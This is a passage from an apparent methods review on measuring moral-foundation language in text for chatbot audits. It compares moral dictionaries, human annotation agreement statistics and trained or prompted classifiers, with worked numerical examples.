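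Even in its moral sense, a word can mean different things to different speakers. A chatbot that calls a flat tax fair and one that calls a progressive tax fair would get the same Fairness score. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, took sentences with MFD 2.0 words from speeches by American and British politicians, removed the moral word and turned the rest of each sentence into a vector. Liberals and conservatives used similar moral terms, but the sentences around those terms differed systematically, most clearly for Loyalty in the United States and Fairness in Britain. Because the two sides might simply have been talking about different issues, Kraft and Klemmensen also examined presidential debates, where both candidates have to discuss the same topics, and report that these supported the finding.

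Dictionary scores can also go wrong when a text reports someone else's views, because a word count doesn't show whose concern a word expresses. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the German parliament, where a member of the conservative CDU remarked that the Greens had been calling for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. A dictionary count would attribute the Greens' appeal to fairness to the conservative. Chatbots are probably more exposed to this error than most human writers, since users often ask them to set out both sides. "Opponents call the procedure a sin, and supporters call the ban cruel" adds a Sanctity word and a Care word to a model's profile, even though the model has endorsed neither view.

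Missing inflections cause smaller errors, but these can be systematic. MFD 2.0 includes "deify" but not "deified", so a model that narrates history in the present tense ("The Romans deify Augustus after his death") can score higher than one that uses the past. Stems cause the opposite error by matching unrelated words that begin the same way. The full-word version of the original MFD that Nguyen and colleagues used lists "harmonic" under Care, presumably because it begins with "harm", so an explanation of the harmonic minor scale counts toward Care.

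A reply can also make a moral appeal without using any word in the dictionary. "If you go skiing that weekend, she'll have nobody with her on her birthday" is a fairly strong appeal to Care, but it has no match in the original MFD. Such appeals are common. Rehbein and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the moral frames in German party manifestos named an abstract value such as freedom or justice. Most described an action or a goal, often in plain language. For example, their coders filed "barrier-free accessibility" under Fairness, but none of the dictionaries they tested counted it.

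Stock phrases about safety and harm are a problem specific to chatbots. Suppose a 200-word reply contains one Care word, a density of 0.5 per 100 words. If the model adds "To protect yourself from harm, please speak to a doctor before you start", the reply has three Care words in 213, a density of 1.4. A human reader might reasonably label that sentence Care too. But if a model ends every answer about exercise, diet or sleep with it, the program counts a single stylistic habit thousands of times.

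*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence, from German texts, of how often moral words appear without a moral appeal. Becker and colleagues built a dictionary of about 3,000 words and used it to retrieve passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and Wikipedia discussions. Annotators then judged whether each passage used a moral value to support a demand. They rejected, for example, a passage about researchers collecting data on child poverty. Only 18 per cent of the passages in the training and development sets met the criterion. The share was 45 per cent in the test set, where three experts reread the passages that the first annotators had rejected. The gap shows that the result depends heavily on the reader, but on either figure most passages with a moral word made no such appeal. The MFD may produce a lower rate of false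 positives, because Becker and colleagues deliberately included words such as "guise" that are moral only in some contexts, and because a text can have a moral frame without demanding anything.

### Family words, list overlap and length

MFD 2.0 lists "mother" under Care and "father" under Authority. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on scores using 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. With MFD 2.0, posts containing "father" scored higher on Authority and lower on Care than posts containing "mother". The original MFD also scored "mother" posts higher on Care, as well as on Loyalty. Scores from Mformer, a classifier the same team trained, did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the gap probably comes from the word lists and not from how people write about their parents.

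The effect can be large in a short reply. With the parent changed, the reply about the car keys reads: "Your mother has injured nobody yet, but she could kill someone. Show her respect, and take the car keys today." MFD 2.0 scored the original at 10 per 100 words for both Care and Authority. It scores this version at 15 for Care and 5 for Authority, although the advice and the reasons are identical. In a 200-word reply, one "mother" would add only 0.5 to the Care density. When a terse model is compared with a wordy one, each family word therefore shifts the terse model's scores more.

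Because the dictionaries overlap little, the auditor's choice of dictionary also affects a terse model's profile more than a wordy model's. A 20-word answer may contain only one moral word, which may be in one dictionary and missing from another, while a 400-word answer has many more words that could match each dictionary.

If the auditor counts matches, a wordier model tends to score higher. In these same Reddit posts, the number of matches correlated with post length at 0.98 for eMFD and 0.72 for MFD 2.0. Recording only whether a foundation is present also favours longer replies. If one word in a hundred is a Care word and these words fall at random, a 40-word reply has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 400-word reply has a 98 per cent chance. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 140-word post by someone who has given up on a sister addicted to meth. MFD 2.0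 flags it for Authority because "refuses" appears once, in a sentence about the sister refusing help.

Dividing by length removed the strong correlations, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest doing so if one has to use a dictionary. But an auditor still needs more replies from the terse model to estimate its average equally well, because each Care word in a 20-word reply raises its Care density by 5 per 100 words.

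### Six instruments on the same manifestos

If the instruments measured the same thing with some noise, they should rank texts in a similar order. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, tested this on 810 manifestos by 324 parties in 29 countries. Hopp had led the work on the eMFD. The manifestos were in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, and all had an English version, so every instrument could be applied to the same text. Stecker and Hopp scored 961,455 sentences and averaged the scores for each manifesto.

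The study compared the three dictionaries with three other methods. Distributed dictionary representations (DDR) is the method based on seed words. Contextualized construct representations (CCR) compares whole sentences with items from the MFQ for the virtues and from the Moral Foundations Vignettes for the vices. MoralBERT is a set of classifiers trained on human-labelled social media posts. In the table, relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the last column gives correlations between scores for different foundations from the same instrument.

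| Instrument | Mean score | Relative spread | Correlation between its own foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MFD | 0.05 | 0.93 | almost none |
| MFD 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.89 | almost none |
| eMFD | 0.05 | 0.19 | mostly 0.3 to 0.5 |
| DDR | 0.43 | 0.07 | mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MoralBERT | 0.04 | 1.19 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The means are on different scales, so differences between them prove little. The last column is more worrying, at least for DDR, because manifestos that scored high on one foundation tended to score high on all of them. DDR scores therefore barely distinguished Care from Authority.

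Stecker and Hopp compared the instruments using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if two instruments put the manifestos in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the foundations, most correlations were so low that Stecker and Hopp saw no real connection. The main exception was the correlation between the original MFD and MFD 2.0, which share vocabulary. CCR also correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD. The eMFD showed no relationship with either of the older dictionaries, although all three count words for the same five foundations.

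They then tested translated instruments by scoring each manifesto in its original language with a translated instrument and in English with the English one. For the original MFD, which other researchers had translated into German, Dutch and Spanish, the correlations between the two scores ranged from 0 to above 0.5. The German list did particularly badly on Authority and Sanctity. CCR was the most stable, with correlations mostly around 0.6. They report in the results section that most of the DDR correlations were also above 0.6 and that the MFD's were the lowest overall, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in the discussion section that DDR converged least.

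A low correlation could mean that the translated list is bad, that it picks up moral meanings specific to the language, or that the English version of the manifesto is at fault. An auditor who finds that a chatbot scores higher on Authority in Spanish than in German needs to rule out the word lists as the cause. This applies to *One Model, Many Morals*, which used its machine-translated eMFD on both the models' reasoning and the wording of the moral scenarios.

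Finally, Stecker and Hopp repeated a 2022 study by Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold of whether a party's cultural position predicts the moral language of its manifesto. Expert ratings of this position, available for 92 manifestos, ran from green, alternative and libertarian to traditionalist, authoritarian and nationalist. With the older word lists, more traditionalist parties used less fairness language, but with CCR they used more. The eMFD and DDR mostly showed no relationship between cultural position and any foundation.

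Two researchers could therefore correctly apply different published instruments to the same manifestos and report opposite findings. Results also varied with the language of the manifesto. The MFD linked Care words to more traditionalist parties in the Dutch and German manifestos but to less traditionalist ones in the English manifestos, though real differences between the countries may partly explain this.

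When instruments disagree this much, most of them must be wrong about manifestos, or at least must be measuring something other than what their users think, but the disagreement does not show which ones. Stecker and Hopp had one outside check, the Manifesto Project's human coding of passages on "Traditional Morality". CCR came closest to that coding by far, but the category covers only part of what the five foundations are supposed to cover.

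### Dictionaries against trained coders

Rehbein and colleagues compared dictionary scores more directly with human readings of the same text. They used what six German parties wrote about migration, culture and the media in their manifestos for the 2021 federal election, about 17,900 words and punctuation marks in all. Two trained linguistics students marked every value, action or goal that a text presented as moral or immoral, with instructions to follow the text's stance and ignore their own. One marked 1,084 such frames and the other 1,144.

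The two students often disagreed about where a frame began and ended. Between 75 and 80 per cent of the frames overlapped, but only 45 to 48 per cent matched exactly. Four trained coders then assigned up to two foundations to each frame. All four agreed on a label for 50.6 per cent of the frames, and at least three agreed for 79.7 per cent. Rehbein and colleagues kept only labels with at least three votes.

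They then calculated a score per foundation for each party on each topic, which gave 18 scores to compare. The scores from the two students' frames correlated at 0.79 to 0.98. These correlations somewhat overstate how well the humans agreed, because the same four coders assigned the foundation labels in both sets of frames. They mainly show that the students found similar frames.

The team tested the original MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD against these scores, along with the German and English versions of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary, a list for political texts. They applied the English dictionaries to a machine translation. The coders had found four foundations but no Sanctity, and no dictionary correlated significantly with the human scores on all four. The English political dictionary came closest, with significant correlations for every foundation except Authority. The German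 version was applied to the original text, but its correlations were significant for only two foundations, and both were weak. When the team calculated each foundation's share of all moral words instead of its density, hardly any correlations were significant.

Rehbein and colleagues conclude that dictionaries "are not a valid approach for examining morality in text". Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because even a moderate correlation can fail to reach significance with only 18 scores, and one dictionary's scores did correlate with the human coding on three foundations. But that dictionary was made for political language and tested on it, whereas an auditor of chatbots usually has a general dictionary and text of every kind.

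The team checked individual matches and found that some scores were right for the wrong reason. The coders filed "fighting the causes of flight" under Care because it was about helping refugees, whereas the dictionaries counted "fighting" as a Care vice word. Other scores were wrong. The original MFD gave the Greens a high Authority score because of words such as "legal", "authorities" and "position", including in a sentence about non-profit journalism needing legal certainty. It also scored passages about better conditions for artists, including sick pay, as Sanctity because its Sanctity lists include "sickness", "preserve" and "exploited".

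### Whether the errors cancel out

Defenders of dictionaries can accept all these examples and reply that nobody should score a single sentence. They can argue that over thousands of replies, a miscounted "pocket" in one model's answers will balance a miscounted "joint" in another's.

This works for errors that have nothing to do with which model wrote the text. Suppose an auditor uses a dictionary to decide which replies have a Care frame. The false negative rate is the share of Care replies that the dictionary misses, and the false positive rate is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The share it reports is then:

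*Reported share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate*

Suppose model A uses a Care frame in 30 per cent of its replies and model B in 40 per cent. If the dictionary misses 40 per cent of Care replies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest for both models, the measured rates are 25 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. The measured gap is half the true gap, but the order is correct. If A also ends many answers with a stock safety notice that raises its false positive rate to 40 per cent, its measured rate rises to 46 per cent while B's stays at 30 per cent, which reverses the order. Sampling more replies would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

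Stecker and Hopp had an average of almost 1,200 sentences per manifesto, which should have been enough for random errors to cancel out. Most of the instruments still ranked the manifestos in unrelated orders, so random noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Even a very accurate tool can cause this kind of problem. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) examined Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, on 448,000 comments that people had also rated. Perspective was right 92 per cent of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when writers mentioned their own race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its scores in a statistical model, they found a small relationship between toxicity and likes, which disappeared when they used the human ratings instead. They warn that random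 errors, which only weaken an effect in the simplest regressions, can exaggerate it in more complex ones. They note that the argument also applies to dictionaries.

Transparency is a better defence of dictionary scores. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* acknowledges that its lists treat a word the same way in every sense, but notes that the results are transparent and reproducible. Rehbein and colleagues could trace the Greens' Authority score to the word "legal" because the list is public and each match is visible. It would be much harder to find out why a trained classifier had made the same mistake. But transparency only helps if someone reads the matches in context, and an auditor who reproduces the scores will reproduce their errors too. The eMFD is less transparent in practice, because nearly every matched word contributes a little to all five scores.

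The eMFD predicts how often people share news articles better than the older lists do, though only weakly. Stecker and Hopp suggest that researchers should choose instruments by how well they predict outcomes such as sharing, persuasion and voting. That test is sensible for a study of what moves readers but wrong for an audit, because people may share an article for its topic. The eMFD's Sanctity score was an especially strong predictor, and its highest-weighted Sanctity words include "raping" and "sexually". A news report of a sex crime could therefore score high and be widely shared without making any moral appeal.

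An auditor who wants to keep using a dictionary can have people code a sample of the replies and use their labels to estimate the error rates. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found only one study in 48 that had corrected for errors like this, although 85 per cent reported accuracy figures of some kind. They propose a statistical method for regressions, but for a simple share it is enough to rearrange the formula above:

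*True share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)*

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.40) ÷ 0.20, which is the correct 30 per cent. The sample has to include replies from every model in the comparison. If the auditor had estimated the error rates from B's replies alone, the same formula would put A at 72 per cent.

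## What human annotators agree and disagree about

Human labels can correct a dictionary's scores only if the labels are reliable, and people often disagree about which foundation a text expresses. The best evidence on how often they disagree, and why, comes from three widely used labelled collections, one each of tweets, Reddit comments and news articles.

### The three collections

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues) presents 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, the 2016 US presidential election and the Baltimore protests after Freddie Gray's death. The annotators were 13 undergraduates at the University of Southern California, ten of them liberal to some degree and two conservative. At least three annotators read each tweet, and they could give it any of ten labels, a virtue and a vice label for each foundation, or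 mark it as non-moral.

Even on these topics, moral tweets were too rare for random sampling. For each topic, the team used distributed dictionary representations, the method based on seed words, to find the 500 tweets that scored highest on each of the ten labels, then added 500 tweets that scored near zero. The corpus therefore contains a far higher share of moral language than Twitter did.

The students attended repeated training sessions, and early on they settled disagreements by discussion. Hoover and colleagues told them to be consistent, but not to take shortcuts that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgment. The coding guide warns against reading too literally. For example, someone who tweets that they are going to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is "TOO CUTE" has used a harm word without expressing any concern about harm. The guide also warns against guessing what an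 author meant, and tells annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals and infer intent only when they have strong grounds.

For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then kept the five who performed best, judged partly by how well they agreed with the others. The comments come from 12 forums on American politics, French politics and everyday life, and the team again oversampled comments that scored high for moral language. Annotators read each comment without the post it answered.

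The Reddit annotators also had a label for "thin morality", which covers moral judgments that point to no particular foundation, such as "What he did was absolutely wrong." By majority vote, 2,414 of the 16,123 comments received this label, more than for any single foundation. The Twitter annotators had no such label, so they had to put such judgments under a foundation or call them non-moral.

The news collection is the set of highlights behind the eMFD. Weber, Mangus and colleagues (2018) describe the task in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*. Annotators watched a seven-minute video, read about the foundations and received a short list of rules, one of which was "when in doubt, don't highlight". The team tried to recruit annotators who matched the American population, but 69 per cent of those who finished were Democrats and 22 per cent were Republicans.

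### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two annotators read 1,000 chatbot replies and decide whether each expresses Care and whether it expresses Sanctity. Care is common in these replies and Sanctity is rare.

| | Care | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 450 | 10 |
| Only the first says yes | 50 | 50 |
| Only the second says yes | 50 | 50 |
| Both say no | 450 | 890 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
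| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The annotators made the same decision about 900 replies for each foundation. But the second annotator found Care in 450 of the 500 replies where the first had found it, and Sanctity in only 10 of 60.

Kappa takes account of this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

*Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

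Each annotator marked Sanctity as present in 6 per cent of the replies. If they had picked those replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 89 per cent of decisions, nearly always because both marked it absent. Their actual agreement was barely higher, so kappa is close to zero.

Kappa can be harsh on careful annotators, because a handful of disagreements about a rare category will pull it down a long way. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, removes this effect by setting chance agreement at 50 per cent however rare the category is. For a yes-or-no label, this gives:

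*PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1*

The adjustment can make agreement look better than it is. Among the almost 5,000 hate speech tweets in the Twitter corpus, only 6 received the label for purity, the virtue side of Sanctity, by majority vote. For that label, Hoover and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.10. PABAK was high because the annotators agreed that nearly all the tweets were not about purity, even though they rarely agreed on which ones were.

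### Agreement by foundation

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, calculated PABAK for all three collections. Their version of the Reddit corpus has 17,885 comments, and they combined the virtue and vice sides of each foundation.

| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
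| News | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Much of the 0.83 for Sanctity on Reddit, which looks like the best result in the table, comes from the label's rarity. Trager and colleagues' majority labels include 2,032 comments for Care, 1,047 for Authority, 598 for Loyalty and 323 for Sanctity, and PABAK rises as these counts fall. Two people who each gave the Sanctity label to a random 4.5 per cent of comments would also score about 0.83, so this score alone can't show how much the Reddit annotators agreed about Sanctity.

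Agreement on whether a text expresses any foundation was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit, lower than for any single foundation. This is probably because PABAK counts agreement that a category is absent, and annotators agree on absence less often when the category is as common as "any foundation". It is less likely that people find Authority easier to recognise than morality in general.

The low news scores are also hard to interpret. Each annotator looked for one foundation per article and recorded only what they found, so the data do not distinguish a passage that someone rejected from one that nobody considered. For the same reason, the news score of 1.00 for "any foundation" is meaningless. The gap between the Reddit and news scores does not show that trained students are better annotators than the public, because the texts and tasks also differed.

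### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tweet that reads "no justice, no peace". Annotators labelled it as degradation, the vice side of Sanctity, and as non-moral, but Mokhberian and colleagues consider both labels unrelated to the text. Degradation does look like a careless mistake. The non-moral label is harder to dismiss, because annotators at first also gave it to the CNN headline with this chant.

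Vague borders between categories cause more trouble. Another tweet reports that the police beat Freddie Gray, who was unarmed, and that he needed spinal surgery and died. Two annotators chose harm, two cheating, two betrayal, two non-moral, one authority and one subversion. Most of these labels are defensible, because the tweet describes an injury and an abuse of power by people who were supposed to protect Gray, but also reads like a plain news report.

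Weber and colleagues found similar confusion when they asked students to name the most prominent foundation in a news article. In one pair of highly trained coders, one chose Authority for 25 articles. For those same articles, the other chose Authority for four, Fairness for nine and Care for seven.

Annotators with different moral outlooks can also label the same text differently. In a third tweet about Gray, the writer "couldn't be happier" that six officers have been arrested, imagines how scared Gray was and asks who the thugs are now. According to Mokhberian and colleagues, the tweet's labels depend on whether the annotator supports what the police did. Someone who sympathises with Gray may see a demand for justice, while someone who sympathises with the officers may see an attack on authority. This explanation is plausible, but Mokhberian and colleagues did not measure the annotators'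 views of the police.

Weber and colleagues collected their coders' political views. Across 9,869 pairs of coders, those with similar views about how society should work agreed more often. Pairs also agreed more when they were confident in their decisions and when the articles had a less varied vocabulary. But all the characteristics of coders and texts together explained only 5.6 per cent of the variation in agreement, so politics explains a small part of it at most. In the Twitter corpus, ten of the 13 annotators were liberal, and a more politically mixed group might have disagreed more.

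### Removing noisy labels

Mokhberian and colleagues tested whether discarding doubtful labels would help a classifier. They tried two ways of finding these labels. The first was entropy, which measures how widely the votes on a text are spread across the labels, from zero when every vote goes to the same label to a maximum when the votes are spread evenly. They removed the texts with the highest entropy.

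The second was the silhouette coefficient, which scores a single annotator's label instead of the whole text. It uses an embedding that places texts with similar meanings close together. A label gets a low score if its text lies far from other texts with that label and close to texts with a different one. The team removed the lowest-scoring labels and kept the text's other labels.

Removing labels with low silhouette scores improved classification in all three collections, compared with removing the same amount of data at random. Removing high-entropy texts helped on Twitter and slightly on Reddit, but not on the news articles. Many news passages had a highlight from only one person, so their entropy was zero even if that person had made a mistake.

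These results are weaker than they seem, because the team removed disputed cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. This gave the classifier cleaner examples to learn from, but it also made the test easier. An auditor cannot remove the hard replies from a chatbot's output in the same way.

Filtering also treats unusual labels as errors. If one conservative annotator consistently saw subversion where liberal colleagues saw a call for justice, the silhouette method would tend to discard that annotator's labels. Mokhberian and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest balancing removals across demographic groups. They also urge researchers to publish each annotator's decisions so that others can check whose labels were removed.

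### Experts and crowds

Researchers disagree about whether a few trained coders or many ordinary readers should label the text. Weber and colleagues compared three groups of students coding political news. Nineteen honours students had studied the theory for course credit and met every week to practise. Three research assistants had an hour of online training and weekly meetings. More than 220 other students had only the hour of training. For the main foundation of an article, average kappa between pairs of coders was 0.20 among the honours students, 0.15 among the research assistants and 0.13 among the other students. When students coded the people and organisations in the articles instead, the averages were 0.21, 0.14 and 0.09.

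Training may have helped a little, but even the best group fell far short of the 0.8 agreement that researchers usually want. Weber and colleagues conclude that training makes no substantial difference, because people recognise moral content by quick intuition, which lessons do little to change. They suspect that the high agreement in earlier studies, usually above 0.7, came from coders discussing cases until they had adapted to one another. If so, the training in those studies increased agreement without making the labels more accurate.

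The experiment was a hard test of trained coding, though, because students had to choose the most prominent foundation in a whole article. Hoover and colleagues had asked their annotators for a dominant foundation and found that they agreed far less about this than about whether a foundation was present. Their guide therefore recommends a separate yes-or-no decision for each foundation. The trained students might have done much better on that task.

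Weber and colleagues then switched to crowd annotators who highlighted text, and describe the resulting agreement as acceptable. They measured agreement by checking whether each highlight's wording was most similar to that of other highlights from people looking for the same foundation. Random matching among the five foundations would succeed 20 per cent of the time. In the general-population group, the success rate was between 22 and 25 per cent for four foundations and 31 per cent for Sanctity, though the method inflates the Sanctity figure. The results were reliably better than those for simulated random highlights, but only by a small margin. They are not comparable with kappa, so they don't show that the crowd agreed more than the students had.

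The two camps disagree less than the argument suggests. Hoover and colleagues also warn that too much training hides real disagreement. Trager and colleagues repeat the warning, although they chose their final five annotators partly for agreeing with others. For an audit, the choice of coders depends on the claim. If the auditor claims that a reply meets a written definition of Authority, the coders need to know that definition well. If the claim is that users will hear an appeal to authority, the judgments of a broad group of ordinary readers are better evidence.

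### Merging several labels into one

Most researchers merge the annotators' decisions into a single label for each text. That label can depend heavily on the rule used to merge them, as the tweet about Gray's spinal surgery shows. It received two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral, and one each for authority and subversion. These votes could have come from four people, two of whom found nothing moral in the tweet.

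| Rule | Result for the tweet |
|---|---|
| Any annotator | harm, cheating, betrayal, authority and subversion |
| At least half | harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral |
| More than half | no label |
| Most votes, with ties broken at random | one of harm, cheating, betrayal or non-moral |
| Statistical model | a probability for each label |

Hoover and colleagues count half the votes as a majority, so they would label the tweet both moral and non-moral. If a fifth annotator had chosen none of these labels, none would have passed. Most of the election tweets had four annotators, and among those with an even number, 61 per cent of the labels that passed did so with exactly half the votes. Mokhberian and colleagues used the fourth rule, so for this tweet they would have had to pick one of four labels at random.

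The statistical model needs more explanation. Skorski and Landowska used a version of the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates two things together: how likely each text is to express a foundation, and how often each annotator misses it or flags it wrongly. A vote from someone who rarely flags a foundation wrongly then counts for more. In their results for Care on Twitter, the average annotator missed 50 per cent of the tweets that expressed it and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the rest. If one tweet in five expresses Care and all four annotators have these average error rates, two votes out of four give:

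*Odds of Care = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.50 ÷ 0.07)² × (0.50 ÷ 0.93)² ≈ 3.7*

The probability that Care is present is about 79 per cent, even though the vote was tied. A yes counts for more than a no because these annotators miss Care much more often than they mark it when it is absent.

Each rule makes a different assumption about whether a right answer exists. Under the any-annotator rule, a label can mean that at least one reader saw the foundation. This requires no single correct reading, but it keeps every annotator's mistakes. A majority label can mean what most readers see or a guess at the truth. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each text has a true label, which annotators identify imperfectly. If the annotators were divided by their views of the police, the model would treat one side as less accurate. It also could not recover a concern that all of them overlooked.

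Skorski and Landowska report that human annotators missed an average of 53 per cent of moral content across the foundations and collections. This figure also assumes that each text has a single right reading, and someone who rejects that assumption could describe many of the misses as disagreement. An auditor can avoid choosing between these views by reporting how the votes were split, for example that half the annotators saw Care in a reply. The merging rule also affects how accurate a machine looks when researchers test it against the merged labels.

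### From everyday talk to chatbot replies

Trager and colleagues mention that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday conversation, and people seem to overestimate how common it is. Asked in several ways, 581 American adults estimated on average that 21.5 per cent of their daily conversation touched on morality. Annotators read 50,961 transcribed snippets from phones carried by 542 other Americans and found a moral foundation in only 3.9 per cent, or 4.7 per cent when thin morality was included. The gap is large, although the two measures differ, since a long conversation can touch on morality once and yield many snippets that don't. The people recorded were also not a cross-section of the country, and included cancer patients and recently separated adults.

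If moral appeals are equally rare in ordinary chatbot use, human coding of randomly chosen replies will be slow and produce many false positives. Suppose 40 replies in 1,000 express Care, and one person codes them all with the average error rates that Skorski and Landowska estimate for Care on Reddit, missing 42 per cent of the replies that express it and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of those that don't. They would find 23 of the 40 and wrongly flag about 50 others. Having several people code each reply would help, as would oversampling replies that are likely to make moral appeals, provided the auditor corrects for the oversampling before reporting how often the model's replies make them.

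All three collections consist of human writing from before chatbots were widely used, and labels do not transfer easily even between two social media sites. Trager and colleagues trained one classifier on the Twitter corpus and another on the Reddit corpus, then tested both on tweets. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. For Care, the classifier trained on tweets scored 0.75 and the one trained on Reddit 0.53. The gap was wider for Fairness, at 0.82 and 0.35, partly because the Reddit corpus splits Fairness into two labels.

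A tweet usually makes one point in the writer's own voice, whereas a chatbot may take 300 words to set out what supporters and opponents of a policy believe. An annotator who marks each foundation as present or absent in the whole reply could reasonably mark them all present. Such replies resemble news articles, which Weber and colleagues consider a worst case for moral coding because journalists try to inform without taking sides. The low agreement between annotators on news may therefore be a better guide to their agreement on chatbot replies than the higher figures from Twitter and Reddit.

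An auditor who wants a human standard for chatbot text should have people label replies from the models under study. Labelling each passage separately would keep a single sentence from determining the code for a whole page. Annotators should also record whether the chatbot makes a moral appeal itself or reports someone else's, because a label for the whole reply doesn't show the difference.

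## Trained classifiers and language models as coders

An audit can cover 100,000 replies, far more than a team of annotators can label. An auditor who distrusts word counts can have people label a sample and use a model to label the rest. The model can be a small one trained on labelled examples or a large general-purpose one given instructions in a prompt. Both kinds can use context, so they can treat "kill" differently in "he could kill someone" and "these shoes kill my feet". Their error rates are hard to establish because they depend on whose labels count as correct.

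### Training a small model on labelled text

Fine-tuning starts with a language model that has already learned general patterns of English. Researchers give it labelled texts, compare its output with each label and adjust the model to reduce the error. Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer, a classifier published in 2024, by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model that is very small by current standards. Their 87,135 texts came from the Twitter, Reddit and news collections. They trained on nine tenths of them and tested on the rest. A text counted as expressing a foundation if at least one annotator had marked that foundation. They trained five copies of the model, one for each foundation. Each copy gives a text a score between 0 and 1.

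The team measured performance with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random text with a given moral foundation higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scoring texts by their similarity to seed words gave AUCs of 0.51 to 0.59, depending on the foundation, and the dictionaries did somewhat better. A simple statistical model using sentence embeddings reached 0.76 to 0.81, and Mformer reached 0.83 to 0.85.

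Switching from MFD 2.0 to Mformer, the better coder, also changed a finding about Reddit posts on family and marriage conflicts. Every foundation except Fairness was prominent when the posts were coded with MFD 2.0, but only Loyalty was prominent with Mformer.

A score between 0 and 1 needs a cut-off. One case study counted a post as expressing a foundation if its score for that foundation was in the top 20 per cent. This works for comparing posts within one collection, but an auditor who applied it separately to each chatbot would find every foundation in 20 per cent of every chatbot's replies.

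In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) built a more recent classifier, CHARM, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used only 30 per cent of the training texts from the same three collections, but added tweets in four languages. Annotators had marked the words in these tweets that justified each label. CHARM also uses scores from the Morality as Cooperation dictionary. Without those scores, its F1 on debate arguments fell from 0.54 to 0.43, so a word list can still help a model that processes the whole text.

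### Prompting a large model

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that asking a large model about one foundation at a time, such as whether a text expresses Care, works badly. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about all five foundations in a single prompt instead, F1 on Reddit comments rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for Authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for Sanctity. They recovered most of this improvement with separate questions when they told the model which labels the text had received for the other four foundations. This suggests that the model uses its label for one foundation to choose the next.

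If the labels influence one another, a mistake about Care can cause a mistake about Authority. When an auditor reports that a chatbot tends to combine the two, the pattern may come from the coder rather than the chatbot.

Adding definitions of the foundations, labelled examples, word lists or a request for reasons brought no significant further gain. Definitions did help with the less familiar categories of Morality as Cooperation, possibly because the training data contained less about that theory. For the moral foundations, the model probably relies on the meanings it learned in training for terms such as "Authority", so an auditor who has written a narrower definition needs to check that the model follows it.

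### What happens on a new kind of text

Fu and Rizoiu compared these coders on texts like those in the training collections and on texts from elsewhere. MoVa, the single-prompt method, uses GPT-4o-mini without task-specific training, so all the texts were equally new to it. Each cell gives AUC, with F1 in brackets.

| Text | Mformer | CHARM | MoVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 (0.77) | 0.87 (0.72) | 0.77 (0.57) |
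| Reddit comments | 0.84 (0.66) | 0.91 (0.72) | 0.80 (0.48) |
| News sentences | 0.72 (0.53) | 0.83 (0.55) | 0.68 (0.37) |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 (0.51) | 0.87 (0.54) | 0.87 (0.49) |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.77 (0.46) | 0.76 (0.52) |
| Rules of thumb derived from chatbot replies | 0.70 (0.44) | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.75 (0.51) |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes | 0.81 (0.52) | 0.89 (0.67) | 0.96 (0.69) |

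The trained classifiers do best on text like their training data and lose much of their lead over prompting on other text. The figures in brackets matter more for an audit. On debate arguments, all three coders rank texts well, with AUCs of 0.86 or 0.87, but their F1 scores are around 0.5. A coder can rank texts in roughly the right order and still put the cutoff between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place, and the percentages an auditor reports depend on that cutoff.

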